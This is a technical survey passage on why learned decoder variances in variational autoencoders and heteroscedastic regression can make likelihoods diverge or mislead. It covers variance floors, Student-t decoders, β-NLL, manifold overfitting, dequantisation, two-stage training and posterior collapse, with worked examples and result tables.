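Mattei and Frellsen also plotted upper limits on the log-likelihood of any model with the floor. Proposition 2 gives the simpler limit. If every eigenvalue of the decoder's covariance is at least ξ, no Gaussian density can exceed (2πξ)^(−p/2), and averaging over z cannot raise it further. For p = 560 pixels and ξ = 0.0625, the limit is 262 nats per image. A tighter limit comes from treating the decoder as a special case of a mixture with arbitrary components. They prove that, with the floor, the best such mixture needs at most n components for n training images, so one can search for it with EM. An ELBO above this mixture's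 log-likelihood must come from variances below the floor. On the Frey faces, they found that stopping unconstrained training when the ELBO reached that level gave better results than imposing the floor.

EM may find only a local optimum, in which case the computed limit is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the log-likelihood.

### What a variance floor does

Models of binary data don't need a variance floor. A Bernoulli decoder, which models yes-or-no outputs, assigns probabilities that can't exceed 1, so its log-likelihood can't exceed zero (Mattei and Frellsen's Proposition 3). This is why Hoffman and Johnson's models of binarised digits were safe from divergence.

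For continuous data, Mattei and Frellsen recommend adding a constant ξ to the diagonal of the covariance that the decoder outputs. The likelihood then has a finite upper limit, but a model can still come close to it by memorising the training set. A mixture with one component of variance ξ centred on each of n images, each with weight 1/n, gives every image a log-density within log n of the absolute limit, or 7.6 nats for the 1,965 faces. Mattei and Frellsen show in their Theorem 3 that a sufficiently flexible decoder can come arbitrarily close to the best mixture, so it can match this one.

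The size of the floor therefore matters a good deal, and many implementations use one far too small to act as a statistical constraint. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, add 10⁻⁸ to each variance. This prevents division by zero but still allows a log-density of up to 8.3 nats per output, or about 6,500 nats for an image of 784 pixels.

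*Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) objects to setting a variance floor by clipping, because clipping introduces a discontinuity that complicates the exact computation of the reconstruction term and may make optimisation less stable. The paper's decoder instead outputs the inverse of the standard deviation, but this does not by itself limit the density, since the inverse can grow without bound. Adding a constant to the variance, as Mattei and Frellsen suggest, sets a floor without a discontinuity.

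### Weight decay and priors on the variance

Weight decay subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the objective. Mattei and Frellsen think it is likely to help, and one can check that it does for their decoder. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, this decoder can lower a log-variance only in proportion to its output weights and biases. The log-likelihood therefore grows at most linearly in them, and a quadratic penalty on both eventually outgrows it.

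The argument doesn't hold for deeper networks. In a ReLU network, hidden units pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. With three layers of weights, the log-variance can fall in proportion to the cube of the weights' overall scale, so a quadratic penalty no longer caps the likelihood.

A prior on the variance penalises the narrow decoder directly. In *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues tried a prior that subtracts b/σ² from the objective for each output with variance σ². Like Chen's penalty on mixture components, this gives the objective a maximum. The best variance for an output with squared error e² is then e² + 2b.

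That formula explains why they found b hard to set. They standardised their data to unit variance, so b = 1 inflates the learned variance by twice the variance of the data. On the Satellite dataset, which has 36 measurements per record, the test log-likelihood was −1.9 without the prior, −50.9 with b = 1 and −1.9 with b = 0.001. On SMTP, a dataset of network connections, they tried a range of values and none did significantly better than no prior.

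Some priors are too weak to prevent collapse. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes a network that corrects simulations of turbulent flow, with a Gamma prior on its predicted standard deviation σ. With shape a and rate b, the prior adds (a − 1) log σ − bσ to the log-density. When the mean fits a training point exactly, the Gaussian log-density adds −log σ. If the two have equal weight, their sum behaves like (a − 2) log σ as σ approaches zero, so the prior prevents the divergence only if a is at least 2. The implementation also adds 10⁻⁸ to σ inside the prior's logarithm, so the penalty stops growing once σ is well below 10⁻⁸. Strictly speaking, the network still needs a floor on σ.

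### Student-t decoders

Takahashi and colleagues, unlike Mattei and Frellsen, were concerned that training becomes erratic well before the variance reaches zero. They trained a Gaussian variational autoencoder on a tenth of the 95,156 SMTP records. The loss was unstable and jumped sharply in the 983rd pass through the data. The increase came mainly from records for which the decoder's variance was already tiny. They named this the zero-variance problem. If σ² is 10⁻⁸, an error of only 0.01 in the mean adds 5,000 nats to the loss.

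Their remedy is to put a Gamma prior on the inverse variance, let the prior's parameters depend on z, and integrate the variance out. The decoder's distribution then becomes a Student-t, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. A parameter λ sets how narrow it is, and the degrees of freedom ν set how heavy the tails are. In the example above, a Student-t with λ = 10⁸ and ν = 1 has a log-density of −1.1, compared with −4,992 for the Gaussian.

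In tests on five datasets, with ten runs each, the Student-t decoder had higher test log-likelihoods than the Gaussian on three: 0.8 against −1.2 on SMTP, 77.0 against 45.4 on Aloi (27 features of object images) and 69.5 against 15.5 on Thyroid (21 medical measurements). The two did about equally well on Cancer and Satellite, where the Gaussian model had trained stably. Changing the batch size or learning rate did not bring the Gaussian model up to the Student-t's level on SMTP.

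The Student-t makes training more stable, but it doesn't bound the likelihood. Its peak density is proportional to √λ, and the network can raise λ indefinitely. Its heavy tails also allow the likelihood to diverge in a new way. Suppose the decoder ignores z and centres a Student-t on one of n training points. As λ grows, that point gains ½ log λ per output, while each other point loses only (ν/2) log λ. If ν is below 1/(n − 1), the gain exceeds the total loss and the log-likelihood diverges. The ELBO diverges too, because when the decoder ignores z, an encoder that outputs the prior is exact, which makes both the KL term and the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood zero. Takahashi and colleagues require only that ν be positive. Seitzer and colleagues, who used the same decoder as a baseline, kept ν above 2, which prevents this particular divergence, and also set a minimum variance.

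### When small variances hide badly fitted points

Seitzer and colleagues studied regression networks that predict a mean and a variance for a target y from an input x. The output layer is the same as in a Gaussian decoder, with x in place of z. They found a second problem with learned variances, which occurs even when nothing diverges.

The gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is (y − μ)/σ², so for the same error, points with smaller predicted variance have more influence on training. Seitzer and colleagues showed this with 1,000 points on the curve 0.4 sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network starts with a roughly straight line and predicts a large variance everywhere. Once it fits one stretch of the curve down to the noise, it shrinks σ there to 0.01, while σ stays near 0.28 where the line still misses the curve. An error in the fitted stretch then has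 about 800 times the weight of an equal error where the fit is still poor. The rest of the curve barely influences training, and the network keeps modelling it as noise. After ten million updates it still hadn't learned the curve, whereas a network trained with ordinary squared error learned it in about 100,000.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's log-density by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. At β = 0 this is ordinary likelihood training, and at β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. They recommend starting with β = 0.5. The weighted total is no longer a log-likelihood or a bound on one, and they advise monitoring training with the original objective.

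They also trained variational autoencoders with these losses on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The table gives averages over five runs. VBEM and VBEM* are methods by Stirn and Knowles that treat the inverse variance as another latent variable, with its own prior and KL term. The two methods use different priors.

| Decoder | MNIST error | MNIST log-density | Fashion error | Fashion log-density |
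|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance fixed at 1 | 0.153 | −730 | 0.143 | −729 |
| Gaussian, ordinary likelihood | 0.237 | 2,116 | 0.170 | 1,940 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5 | 0.151 | 2,220 | 0.125 | 1,639 |
| Student-t | 0.273 | 4,291 | 0.182 | 2,857 |
| VBEM | 0.114 | 719 | 0.108 | 660 |
| VBEM* | 0.176 | 3,213 | 0.150 | 2,244 |

The Student-t decoder has the highest log-density and the worst reconstructions on both datasets, while VBEM has the best reconstructions and the lowest log-density of any learned variance shown. Learning the variance by ordinary likelihood raised the MNIST log-density by more than 2,800 nats over the fixed variance, yet the reconstructions got worse. Nearly all of the fixed-variance model's −730 nats is the constant −½ log 2π for each of 784 pixels, so the improvement comes from narrower densities rather than better reconstructions. The measure also favours narrow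 densities because it averages the decoder's density over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for that image, with no KL term to penalise them. It therefore isn't a lower bound on log p(x).

Seitzer and colleagues also found that samples from the Student-t and VBEM models were less clear than those from β-NLL. In their robotics data, the points that ordinary likelihood training treated as noise were the most important ones, where objects interacted.

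### Fitting the variance to errors on new data

β-NLL changes how fast the network learns from each point, but the best variance for a point is still its squared error. If the network fits its training targets exactly, that error is zero. Chen and colleagues point out that, for a single Gaussian, their natural-gradient method amounts to β-NLL with β = 1, and it has the same limitation. Seitzer and colleagues themselves warn that without a floor, training may become unstable as the variance nears zero.

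Recent results fit this division between the two problems. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) reports that, on the regression dataset Kin8nm, β-NLL raised an R² score, which measures how regularly the variance contracts, from 0.158 to 0.948. Choosing the best of ten training runs raised it only to 0.583, and training for longer to 0.511. But *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which compares methods for inferring a simulator's parameters from its output, reports that networks trained with β-NLL remained overconfident, as did networks trained with a loss that separates the gradients of the mean and the variance. β-NLL improved the test log-likelihood by about 0.9 nats. Cross-fitting, which fits the variance to errors on data held out when fitting the mean, improved it by more than ten times as much.

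*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) explains why the learned variances can collapse. Once a network fits every training target exactly, the loss only pushes each variance towards zero, and the push strengthens as the variance shrinks. The paper proposes fitting the variance on held-out data, as Nix and Weigend recommended for small networks in 1994. A network that has memorised its training set still makes errors on new data, so the fitted variance doesn't collapse. The alternative is to regularise the mean and variance, but the paper argues that the tuning is often impractical for large models.

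Held-out fitting is not yet the default. *CAAL* (2026), which predicts atmospheric measurements, still compares its own objective with β-NLL, a loss that keeps the variance from influencing the mean, and a different parametrisation of the Gaussian. For variational autoencoders, *Generative Models* (2026) repeats the warning that learning a variance for each input can lead to degenerate solutions without proper regularisation. Many practitioners avoid this problem by using a single variance, fixed or learned, for all outputs. Mattei and Frellsen suggest that the difficulty of learning variances may explain this choice, and Seitzer and colleagues attribute the choice mainly to the poor fits from ordinary likelihood training.

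## One shared variance and data that fill few dimensions

A decoder with a single variance γ for all outputs and images can't make the likelihood diverge by fitting one training image closely, because the tiny γ this requires would magnify its errors on the others. The likelihood can still go to infinity if the decoder reconstructs every image well, but in that case the model may be converging to the correct distribution.

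### Gains and costs as the variance falls

Let d be the number of outputs, and suppose the data lie on a smooth r-dimensional surface, where r < d. For example, photographs of one object from different angles may each have thousands of pixels but differ only in the camera's position, which a few numbers describe.

If the decoder's mean is μ(z), the reconstruction term averaged over the data is

−(d/2) log(2πγ) − E‖x − μ(z)‖² / (2γ)

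Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives

γ = E‖x − μ(z)‖² / d

so the best shared variance is the mean squared reconstruction error per output. At this value, the second part of the reconstruction term is always −d/2. As the error falls, the reconstruction term therefore rises as (d/2) log(1/γ).

Smaller errors require more precise codes. If the encoder's variance in a latent that the decoder uses is s², the randomness in the code adds an error roughly proportional to s². To keep the total error at dγ, the encoder must shrink s² in proportion to γ. A Gaussian's KL term contains −½ log s² for each latent, so r precise latents cost (r/2) log(1/γ). The encoder can set any spare latents to the prior at no cost, and the decoder can ignore them. The net result is

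ELBO ≈ ((d − r)/2) log(1/γ) + constant

Dai and Wipf (2019) derived these rates in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*. They also explain why the encoder needs at least r precise latents, even though using fewer would reduce the KL term. With fewer, some reconstruction error would remain, and dividing it by an ever smaller γ would send the objective to minus infinity.

A line in the plane is an example with d = 2 and r = 1. Let the data be the points (t, 0), with t drawn from a standard Gaussian, and let the decoder's mean be (z, 0). The exact posterior is Gaussian, so the encoder can match it and the gap is zero. When γ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the average reconstruction term rises from 2.27 to 6.87 and the KL term rises from 2.30 to 4.61, so the ELBO rises from −0.04 to 2.27. The model also gets closer to the true distribution.

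An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has d = 784. *On the Value of Infinite Gradients in Variational Autoencoder Models* (Dai, Wenliang and Wipf, 2021) cites earlier work in which a variational autoencoder reconstructed these digits accurately with about 15 informative latents, whereas a linear method needed about 100. If r is 15, for example, each tenfold fall in γ adds 903 nats to the reconstruction term and 17 to the KL term, for a net gain of about 885 nats per image.

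Dai and Wipf prove that the Gaussian encoder doesn't prevent this divergence. Their Theorem 3 shows that, for data on a surface of this kind, some sequence of settings sends the likelihood to infinity while the gap goes to zero and the model's probabilities converge to the true ones. In their experiments, γ fell towards zero during training. But a network of limited capacity never reconstructs real images perfectly, so γ may settle at a small positive value.

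The theory describes the surface from which the data are drawn, but training uses only finitely many points on it. Dai and Wipf warn that a very complex decoder can memorise the training set with a single latent dimension, whatever the true value of r. It can do this by passing one curve through all the training images.

### How large a KL weight would stop the growth

Multiplying the KL term by β changes the growth to

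((d − βr)/2) log(1/γ)

The objective stops growing only when β exceeds d/r, which is about 52 in the digit example. At β = 10, each tenfold fall in γ still adds 730 nats. At β = 60, it subtracts 134 nats, and the optimum moves to a larger γ, where reconstructions are imperfect. Dai and colleagues derive the same threshold from a loss that scales as (d − r) log γ. They omit the factor of ½ from every term, so their loss is on twice the scale of the ELBO.

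If the decoder's variance γ is fixed at 1, dividing the whole objective by β shows that the optimum is the same as for an ordinary ELBO with γ = β. Dai and colleagues therefore say that β makes effectively no difference when γ is fixed, since changing one is equivalent to changing the other. When the model learns γ, the term −(d/2) log γ matters, and β and γ are no longer interchangeable.

The weight can also change by accident. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) points out that common implementations average the squared error and the KL term over their dimensions instead of summing them. With 784 pixels and 20 latents, dividing the reconstruction term by 784 and the KL term by 20 is equivalent to setting β to about 39.

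### The argument for letting the variance reach zero

As γ approaches zero, the gradients of the ELBO can grow without limit, which can make training unstable. Dai and colleagues nevertheless argue against removing this divergence. They want a representation that reconstructs the training data perfectly with the fewest latents, which they call an optimal sparse representation. Such a representation helps detect outliers, for example, because spare latents could let the model reconstruct points off the surface.

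Their main theorem covers deterministic autoencoders that minimise a penalty g on the reconstruction error plus a penalty h on the average squared size of each latent. If g and h both have bounded gradients, there are always some data and some family of decoders for which the minimum either leaves reconstruction errors or uses more latents than necessary.

They give the intuition with a winding curve packed into a tiny square. A simple decoder can copy both coordinates, using two latents with very small values. A better decoder uses one latent for the distance along the curve, but that distance may be large. Suppose the two small codes are 0.01 each, the single code is 1, and the penalty applies h(u) = log(u + δ) to each squared code. The total penalty is about 2 log(0.0001), or −18.4, for the two-latent solution. For the one-latent solution it is about log δ, because the unused latent contributes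 log δ and the other almost nothing. The one-latent solution has the lower penalty only if δ is below about 10⁻⁸, which gives h a slope of more than 10⁸ at zero. Packing the curve into a smaller square requires an even steeper slope, so no finite limit on the slope works for every dataset.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all data and decoders. A particular dataset may still have a good solution under a penalty with bounded gradients, and unbounded gradients don't guarantee success either.

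Dai and colleagues also recommend learning γ instead of fixing it near zero from the start. While reconstructions are still poor, the learned γ is large, which makes the objective smoother and limits the gradients. They tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, by training a model with a learned γ and then retraining it from scratch with γ fixed at the final value. The reconstruction errors were nearly identical, but the codes of the retrained model matched the prior much less closely. They attribute the worse match to a poor local optimum with too many active latents. They add that learning γ can be harmful if the latents start to lose information, in which case an upper limit on γ may help.

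Fyffe (2019), in *There and Back Again*, agrees that the ELBO is optimal as the decoder's variance goes to zero, but finds that standard optimisers are unstable in this limit. He proposes a Gaussian likelihood with an upper bound that doesn't depend on the scale of the data, and reports better ELBOs when he combines it with a simplified encoder. Bounding the likelihood removes the infinite reward for perfect reconstruction, while Dai and colleagues would keep that reward and manage the large gradients with smaller steps.

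### Infinite likelihood for the wrong distribution

Finding the surface doesn't guarantee that the model learns how the data are distributed along it. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, illustrate this with data that take the value −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians with a shared standard deviation σ. If they are centred on −1 and 1 and the one at −1 has weight λ, the average log-likelihood for small σ is

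−½ log(2πσ²) + 0.3 log λ + 0.7 log(1 − λ)

The correct weight, λ = 0.3, makes the last two terms −0.611, and λ = 0.8 makes them −1.194. The correct model is better by 0.583 nats at the same σ, but reducing σ by a factor of 1.8 in the wrong model makes up the difference. As σ goes to zero, the likelihood goes to infinity for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on these data and rounded its outputs to −1 or 1, the probability of 1 was 0.53.

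Their general theorem covers smooth distributions on a broad class of surfaces with r smaller than d. For any such distribution, however different from the true one, some sequence of models converges to it while their densities go to infinity everywhere on the surface. They call this manifold overfitting, because "manifold" is the mathematical term for a smooth surface. Each model in the sequence is the chosen distribution with Gaussian noise added, and the amount of noise shrinks towards zero along the sequence.

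For a model that spreads noise of variance γ around the correct surface, the log-density at a data point is approximately

log p(x) ≈ −((d − r)/2) log(2πγ) + log ρ(x)

where ρ is the model's density along the surface. The term with γ measures how tightly the model fits the surface, and log ρ measures how well it fits the distribution on it. Training can improve either one. In the digit example, reducing γ by just 2.6% offsets an error of 10 nats in log ρ.

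This decomposition shows how both results can hold. Dai and colleagues focus on finding the surface with as few latents as possible, which depends on letting γ approach zero. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues focus on the distribution on the surface, which an infinite likelihood leaves undetermined. Dai and colleagues make the same distinction when they call an optimal sparse representation necessary but not sufficient for generating realistic samples.

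More data wouldn't solve the problem. A model whose density diverges at a single training image gives new images low densities, but one that concentrates its density on the whole surface gives them high densities, because new images from the same source lie on that surface too. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that comparing training and test likelihoods can't detect manifold overfitting. Maximising likelihood is also no longer equivalent to minimising KL divergence, because the KL divergence from data on a surface to any model with a density over the full space is infinite.

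Setting a minimum value for γ makes the distribution matter again, because at a fixed γ the correct ρ gives the highest average likelihood. Dai and Wipf warn that a minimum high enough to stop γ from dominating could blur the reconstructions and widen the gap.

### Training in two stages

Dai and Wipf avoid this trade-off by training two autoencoders one after the other:

1. Train a variational autoencoder with a learned γ, so that it finds the surface.
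2. Encode the training images and train a second, much smaller variational autoencoder on the resulting codes.
3. To generate an image, draw a code from the second model and pass it through the first model's decoder.

The same divergence doesn't occur in the second model, because the first encoder fills its spare latents with noise drawn from the prior, which spreads the codes over all the latent dimensions. For the second model, d and r are therefore equal and (d − r) log γ is zero. A separate theorem shows that when the data fill the whole space, as the codes do here, a Gaussian variational autoencoder reaches its optimum only by recovering the true distribution. An ordinary autoencoder would not be a safe substitute in the first stage, because its codes could still lie on a surface of lower dimension.

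The comparison uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones in the features of an image-recognition network, so lower scores are better. The table includes generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a classifier that learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. The autoencoder scores are averages over ten runs.

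| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | 52.0 | 84.6 | 160.5 | 55.9 |
| Learned γ | 54.5 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 60.5 |
| Two stages | 12.6 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 44.4 |
| Best GAN with default settings | about 10 | about 32 | about 70 | about 65 |

Learning γ improved the reconstructions on all four datasets but made the generated samples worse on MNIST and CelebA. The second stage improved the samples on every dataset, though only slightly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It also brought the codes much closer to the prior. On CelebA, the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures this mismatch, fell from 7.42 to 0.29. The comparison with GANs is less exact for CelebA because the two sets of experiments cropped the images differently.

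The stages have to be trained separately. When Dai and Wipf trained them together, the samples were on average no better than those from the first stage alone. They explain that the reconstruction term dominates joint training, so the extra parameters slightly improve the fit to the surface instead of correcting the distribution of the codes.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues generalised the method by proving that any encoder and decoder that reconstruct the data perfectly can serve as the first stage, provided that a second model learns the distribution of the codes. They tested this with 20 latents and a normalising flow, a model that turns Gaussian noise into data through invertible steps. The FID scores below are averages over three runs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

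| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 197.4 | 188.9 | 311.5 | 270.3 |
| Larger one, with Gaussian noise added to the data | 185.9 | 183.4 | 302.2 | 257.8 |
| Autoencoder and flow trained together | 163.2 | 158.5 | 252.6 | 261.8 |
| Autoencoder, then flow | 70.3 | 73.0 | 52.9 | 175.1 |

Training the flow jointly, as a learned prior, helped much less than training it afterwards, so the improvement isn't due to the extra network alone. The networks differ from those of Dai and Wipf, so the scores in the two tables aren't comparable.

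The evidence is more mixed for other types of model. A model that predicts pixels one at a time, trained on noisy MNIST images, had an FID of 34.7, compared with 72.0 for its two-step counterpart, though Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues warn that some of their FID scores are unreliable.

### Pixels stored as whole numbers

Images stored as whole numbers make the mismatch in dimension as large as possible. There are finitely many such images, and a finite set of points has dimension zero, so r = 0. For example, if the 256 values of one pixel are equally common, the true log-probability of each is −log 256, or −5.55. A continuous model can put a Gaussian spike with weight 1/256 on each value. The log-density at every value is then 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 5.05 with 0.00001. The spikes have the right weights and locations in both cases, so the log-density rises only because they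 are narrower.

Dequantisation, the uniform noise that *A note on the evaluation of generative models* adds to each pixel, removes this reward. For a model density q, an image x and noise u between 0 and 1, Jensen's inequality gives

E_u[log q(x + u)] ≤ log E_u[q(x + u)] = log Q(x)

Because u is uniform over a cube of volume 1, the average of q over the noise equals the integral of q over that cube, which is the probability Q(x) that the model assigns to the cube. The cubes for different images don't overlap, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and the training score is therefore a lower bound on an actual log-probability.

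In the one-pixel example, spikes with a standard deviation of 0.001 now score about −42,000, because most of the noisy values fall far from any spike. A flat density over the whole range scores −5.55, which equals the true log-probability.

The noise keeps the objective finite but leaves a strong incentive to fit the surface. Uniform noise of width 1 has a variance of 1/12, so reducing γ below that value gains little. When pixels are scaled to run from 0 to 1, this value is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. In the digit example, reducing γ from 0.01 to this level would still gain about 3,450 nats, far more than a model would usually gain by correcting the distribution along the surface. This is consistent with the experiments of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, in which Gaussian noise had little effect. They argue that manifold overfitting can occur even when the data lie only close to a surface.

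The scale of the pixels also affects the reported value. If the model works with pixel values divided by 256, each cell has width 1/256, and the bound on the log-probability is the average log-density minus log 256 per pixel. The appendix to *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* adds log 256 instead. The constant doesn't affect training, but a score computed this way is too high by 2 log 256, or 11.1 nats, per pixel. For 784 pixels the error is about 8,700 nats, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

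### Learning the noise

Uniform noise gives a valid bound, but it can be loose. Suppose a Gaussian model predicts a pixel's whole-number value with certainty, so that the true log-probability is zero. With uniform noise, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred in the cell with variance 1/12 and scores −0.176 nats. Over 784 pixels the loss is 138 nats, only because the noise distribution is flat and the Gaussian is bell-shaped.

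Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Flow++*, replace the uniform distribution with a learned one, v(u | x), which must stay inside the cell. The bound becomes

log Q(x) ≥ E_v[log q(x + u) − log v(u | x)]

This is an ELBO with the noise as the latent variable. Its gap is the KL divergence from v to the model's distribution of u within the cell, which is zero when the two match. In the example above, a narrow Gaussian model and equally narrow noise would bring the score close to zero.

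Learned noise could collapse to a spike, which would bring back the original problem. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) explains that the term −log v prevents this. When the noise and the model both become ten times narrower in one pixel, log q rises by 2.3 nats and −log v falls by the same amount. The two changes cancel because the noise has as many dimensions as the data.

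In tests on CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues needed 3.292 bits per pixel value with uniform noise and 3.165 with learned noise, a difference of about 270 nats per image. Learned noise also reduced the difference between training and test scores from about 0.06 to 0.02 bits. They compared the models after 400 passes through the data, before training had converged. Some of the improvement may come from a tighter bound rather than a better model. For the same reason, *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that continuous models are at a disadvantage when compared with models that assign probabilities directly to whole-number pixels.

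Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. According to *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023), training fits the model to Gaussian noise around each image, but evaluation uses uniform noise, and this mismatch worsens the measured likelihood. *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise* (2023) describes an alternative from Zheng and colleagues that uses a truncated Gaussian. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes adding noise to whole-number data as standard practice, and says that learned noise takes a lot of computation and is often difficult to train to its optimum.

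### Calibrated decoders

Rybkin and colleagues tested whether a learned shared variance works well in practice. They call a decoder calibrated when its predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. Many applied models instead fix the variance at 1 and tune β by hand, which amounts to searching for a good γ. (They give the relationship as γ = β/2, but the objectives they print give γ = β.)

The σ-VAE learns one shared variance by gradient descent. A variant, the optimal σ-VAE, sets γ at every step to the mean squared error of the current batch, following the formula above. The scores below are for SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10. ELBOs are in nats, and higher is better.

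| Decoder | SVHN ELBO | SVHN FID | CelebA ELBO | CelebA FID | CIFAR-10 ELBO | CIFAR-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance fixed at 1 | −2,184 | 112.5 | −7,173 | 186.5 | −7,186 | 293.7 |
| Variance fixed, β tuned | 3,186 | 27.9 | 2,713 | 61.6 | 331 | 103.0 |
| One variance per pixel | 3,592 | 114.7 | 7,814 | 159.3 | 7,222 | 131.0 |
| Shared variance, gradient descent | 3,349 | 22.3 | 6,374 | 60.7 | 5,435 | 116.1 |
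| Shared variance, computed | 3,333 | 27.3 | 8,446 | 60.3 | 5,677 | 101.4 |

Computing the variance gave samples at least as good as tuning β on all three datasets, and needed only one training run. The learned value was close to the one found by hand. On SVHN it corresponded to β = 0.006, and the best of the five hand-set values was 0.01. Learning the shared variance by gradient descent gave worse samples than tuning β on CIFAR-10.

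These results are more favourable to a learned γ than those of Dai and Wipf, who found that learning γ made samples worse on two of four datasets. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, and the effect of fixing the variance at 1 depends on how the pixels are scaled, so we can't tell from them how much a learned variance helps in general.

Rybkin and colleagues found that shared variances were numerically stable in all of their experiments, even without dequantisation or a floor on the variance. Separate variances for each pixel often diverged quickly, so the team kept each standard deviation above about 0.0025, more than half the distance between adjacent pixel values. With that floor, the per-pixel decoder had a higher ELBO than either shared-variance model on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but worse samples. The team suspects that this decoder concentrates on the pixels that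 are easiest to predict.

In a further test on MNIST, they gradually increased the number of separate variances. The samples got worse, and the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior grew to about 4 nats. They estimate that, with this mismatch, only about one in 50 samples from the prior falls in the region where the decoder works well, even though 4 nats is small compared with ELBOs in the thousands.

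*A note on the evaluation of generative models* gives a simple argument for why likelihood is so insensitive to such failures. Suppose a good image model is mixed with a white-noise model, so that 99% of samples are noise. The density of any real image is still at least a hundredth of what it was under the good model, so its log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Two models of 32-by-32 colour images can differ by thousands of nats, so the mixture can still outscore a model whose samples all look reasonable.

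## Posterior collapse: when the KL term is too strong

Posterior collapse is the opposite of the earlier failures, in which the KL term was too weak to stop a density from growing without limit. The encoder outputs the prior for every input, so the KL term is zero, and the decoder ignores the latents. The true posterior therefore also equals the prior, and there is no gap between the bound and the log-likelihood. The objective stays finite and the model may generate good samples, but its codes carry no information about the data.

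Collapse can also affect only some of the latents. This is harmless for latents the model doesn't need, since a sparse representation would leave them at the prior anyway, but it matters when a latent could have described something in the data.

### Decoders that can do without the latents

Suppose an image has two pixels that are both black half the time and both white otherwise. No model can have an average log-likelihood above −log 2, or about −0.693 nats. A decoder that predicts the pixels independently needs a binary latent to make their colours agree. With that latent, it reconstructs every image perfectly and has a KL term of 0.693 nats. A decoder that predicts the second pixel from the first needs no latent. Its reconstruction loss is 0.693 nats on the first pixel and zero on the second, and its KL term is zero. Both models have an ELBO of −0.693 nats.

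Many text and image decoders predict each word or pixel from the ones before it. With enough capacity, such a decoder can represent any distribution without a latent. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, set limits on what a code can gain. They call the average KL term the rate R and the negative of the reconstruction term the distortion D, so the ELBO is −(R + D). If the data have entropy H, and I is the mutual information between data and codes, then

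H − D ≤ I ≤ R

A code with a KL term of R nats can therefore reduce the distortion D to H − R at best. With networks of unlimited capacity, every split of H between R and D is attainable, and all of them have the same ELBO, −H. Real encoders and priors don't match exactly, and the mismatch adds to R without reducing D. A decoder that models the data well by itself can then achieve the highest ELBO by ignoring the latents.

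Alemi and colleagues trained a model with a pixel-by-pixel decoder on binarised MNIST digits, using different weights β on the KL term.

| β | KL term | Reconstruction term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | −80.6 | −80.6 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | −74.1 | −80.3 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | −8.1 | −128 |
| 0.10 | 156 | −4.8 | −161 |

The model with β = 1.10 generates convincing digits but reconstructs an 8 as a 3. With β = 1, the codes preserve the digit's class and stroke width, yet the ELBO is only 0.3 nats higher. Across 209 runs with 12 architectures, the best ELBO was −80.2, from a model with a KL term of zero, so choosing by ELBO would have selected a model with useless codes.

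### The linear autoencoder

Collapse also occurs with weak decoders. A linear autoencoder has a decoder with mean Wz + b and a shared variance γ, which makes it a variational form of principal component analysis. We can treat each principal direction of the data separately. If the data have variance λ along a direction and the decoder gives it weight w, the model's variance there is w² + γ, and the average log-likelihood is

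−½ log(2π(w² + γ)) − λ / (2(w² + γ))

Let λ be the data's variance along a direction, w the decoder's weight for that direction, and γ the decoder's noise variance. If λ exceeds γ, the marginal likelihood is highest when w² + γ = λ. Otherwise the best weight is zero, because the noise already has at least as much variance as the data. A Gaussian encoder can match the posterior exactly, so the ELBO has the same maximum. When the best weight is nonzero, the KL term averages ½ log(λ/γ) and the mean squared error is γ.

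| Variance λ | w² at γ = 1.5 | KL term | Error | w² at γ = 0.5 | KL term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.490 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.040 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Lowering γ from 1.5 to 0.5 brings back the direction with variance 1. Because a KL weight of β is equivalent to a decoder variance of βγ when γ is fixed, the general condition for survival is λ > βγ. With γ = 0.5 and β = 3, only the direction with variance 4 survives. (The threshold of d/r for data on a thin surface applies when the model learns γ.)

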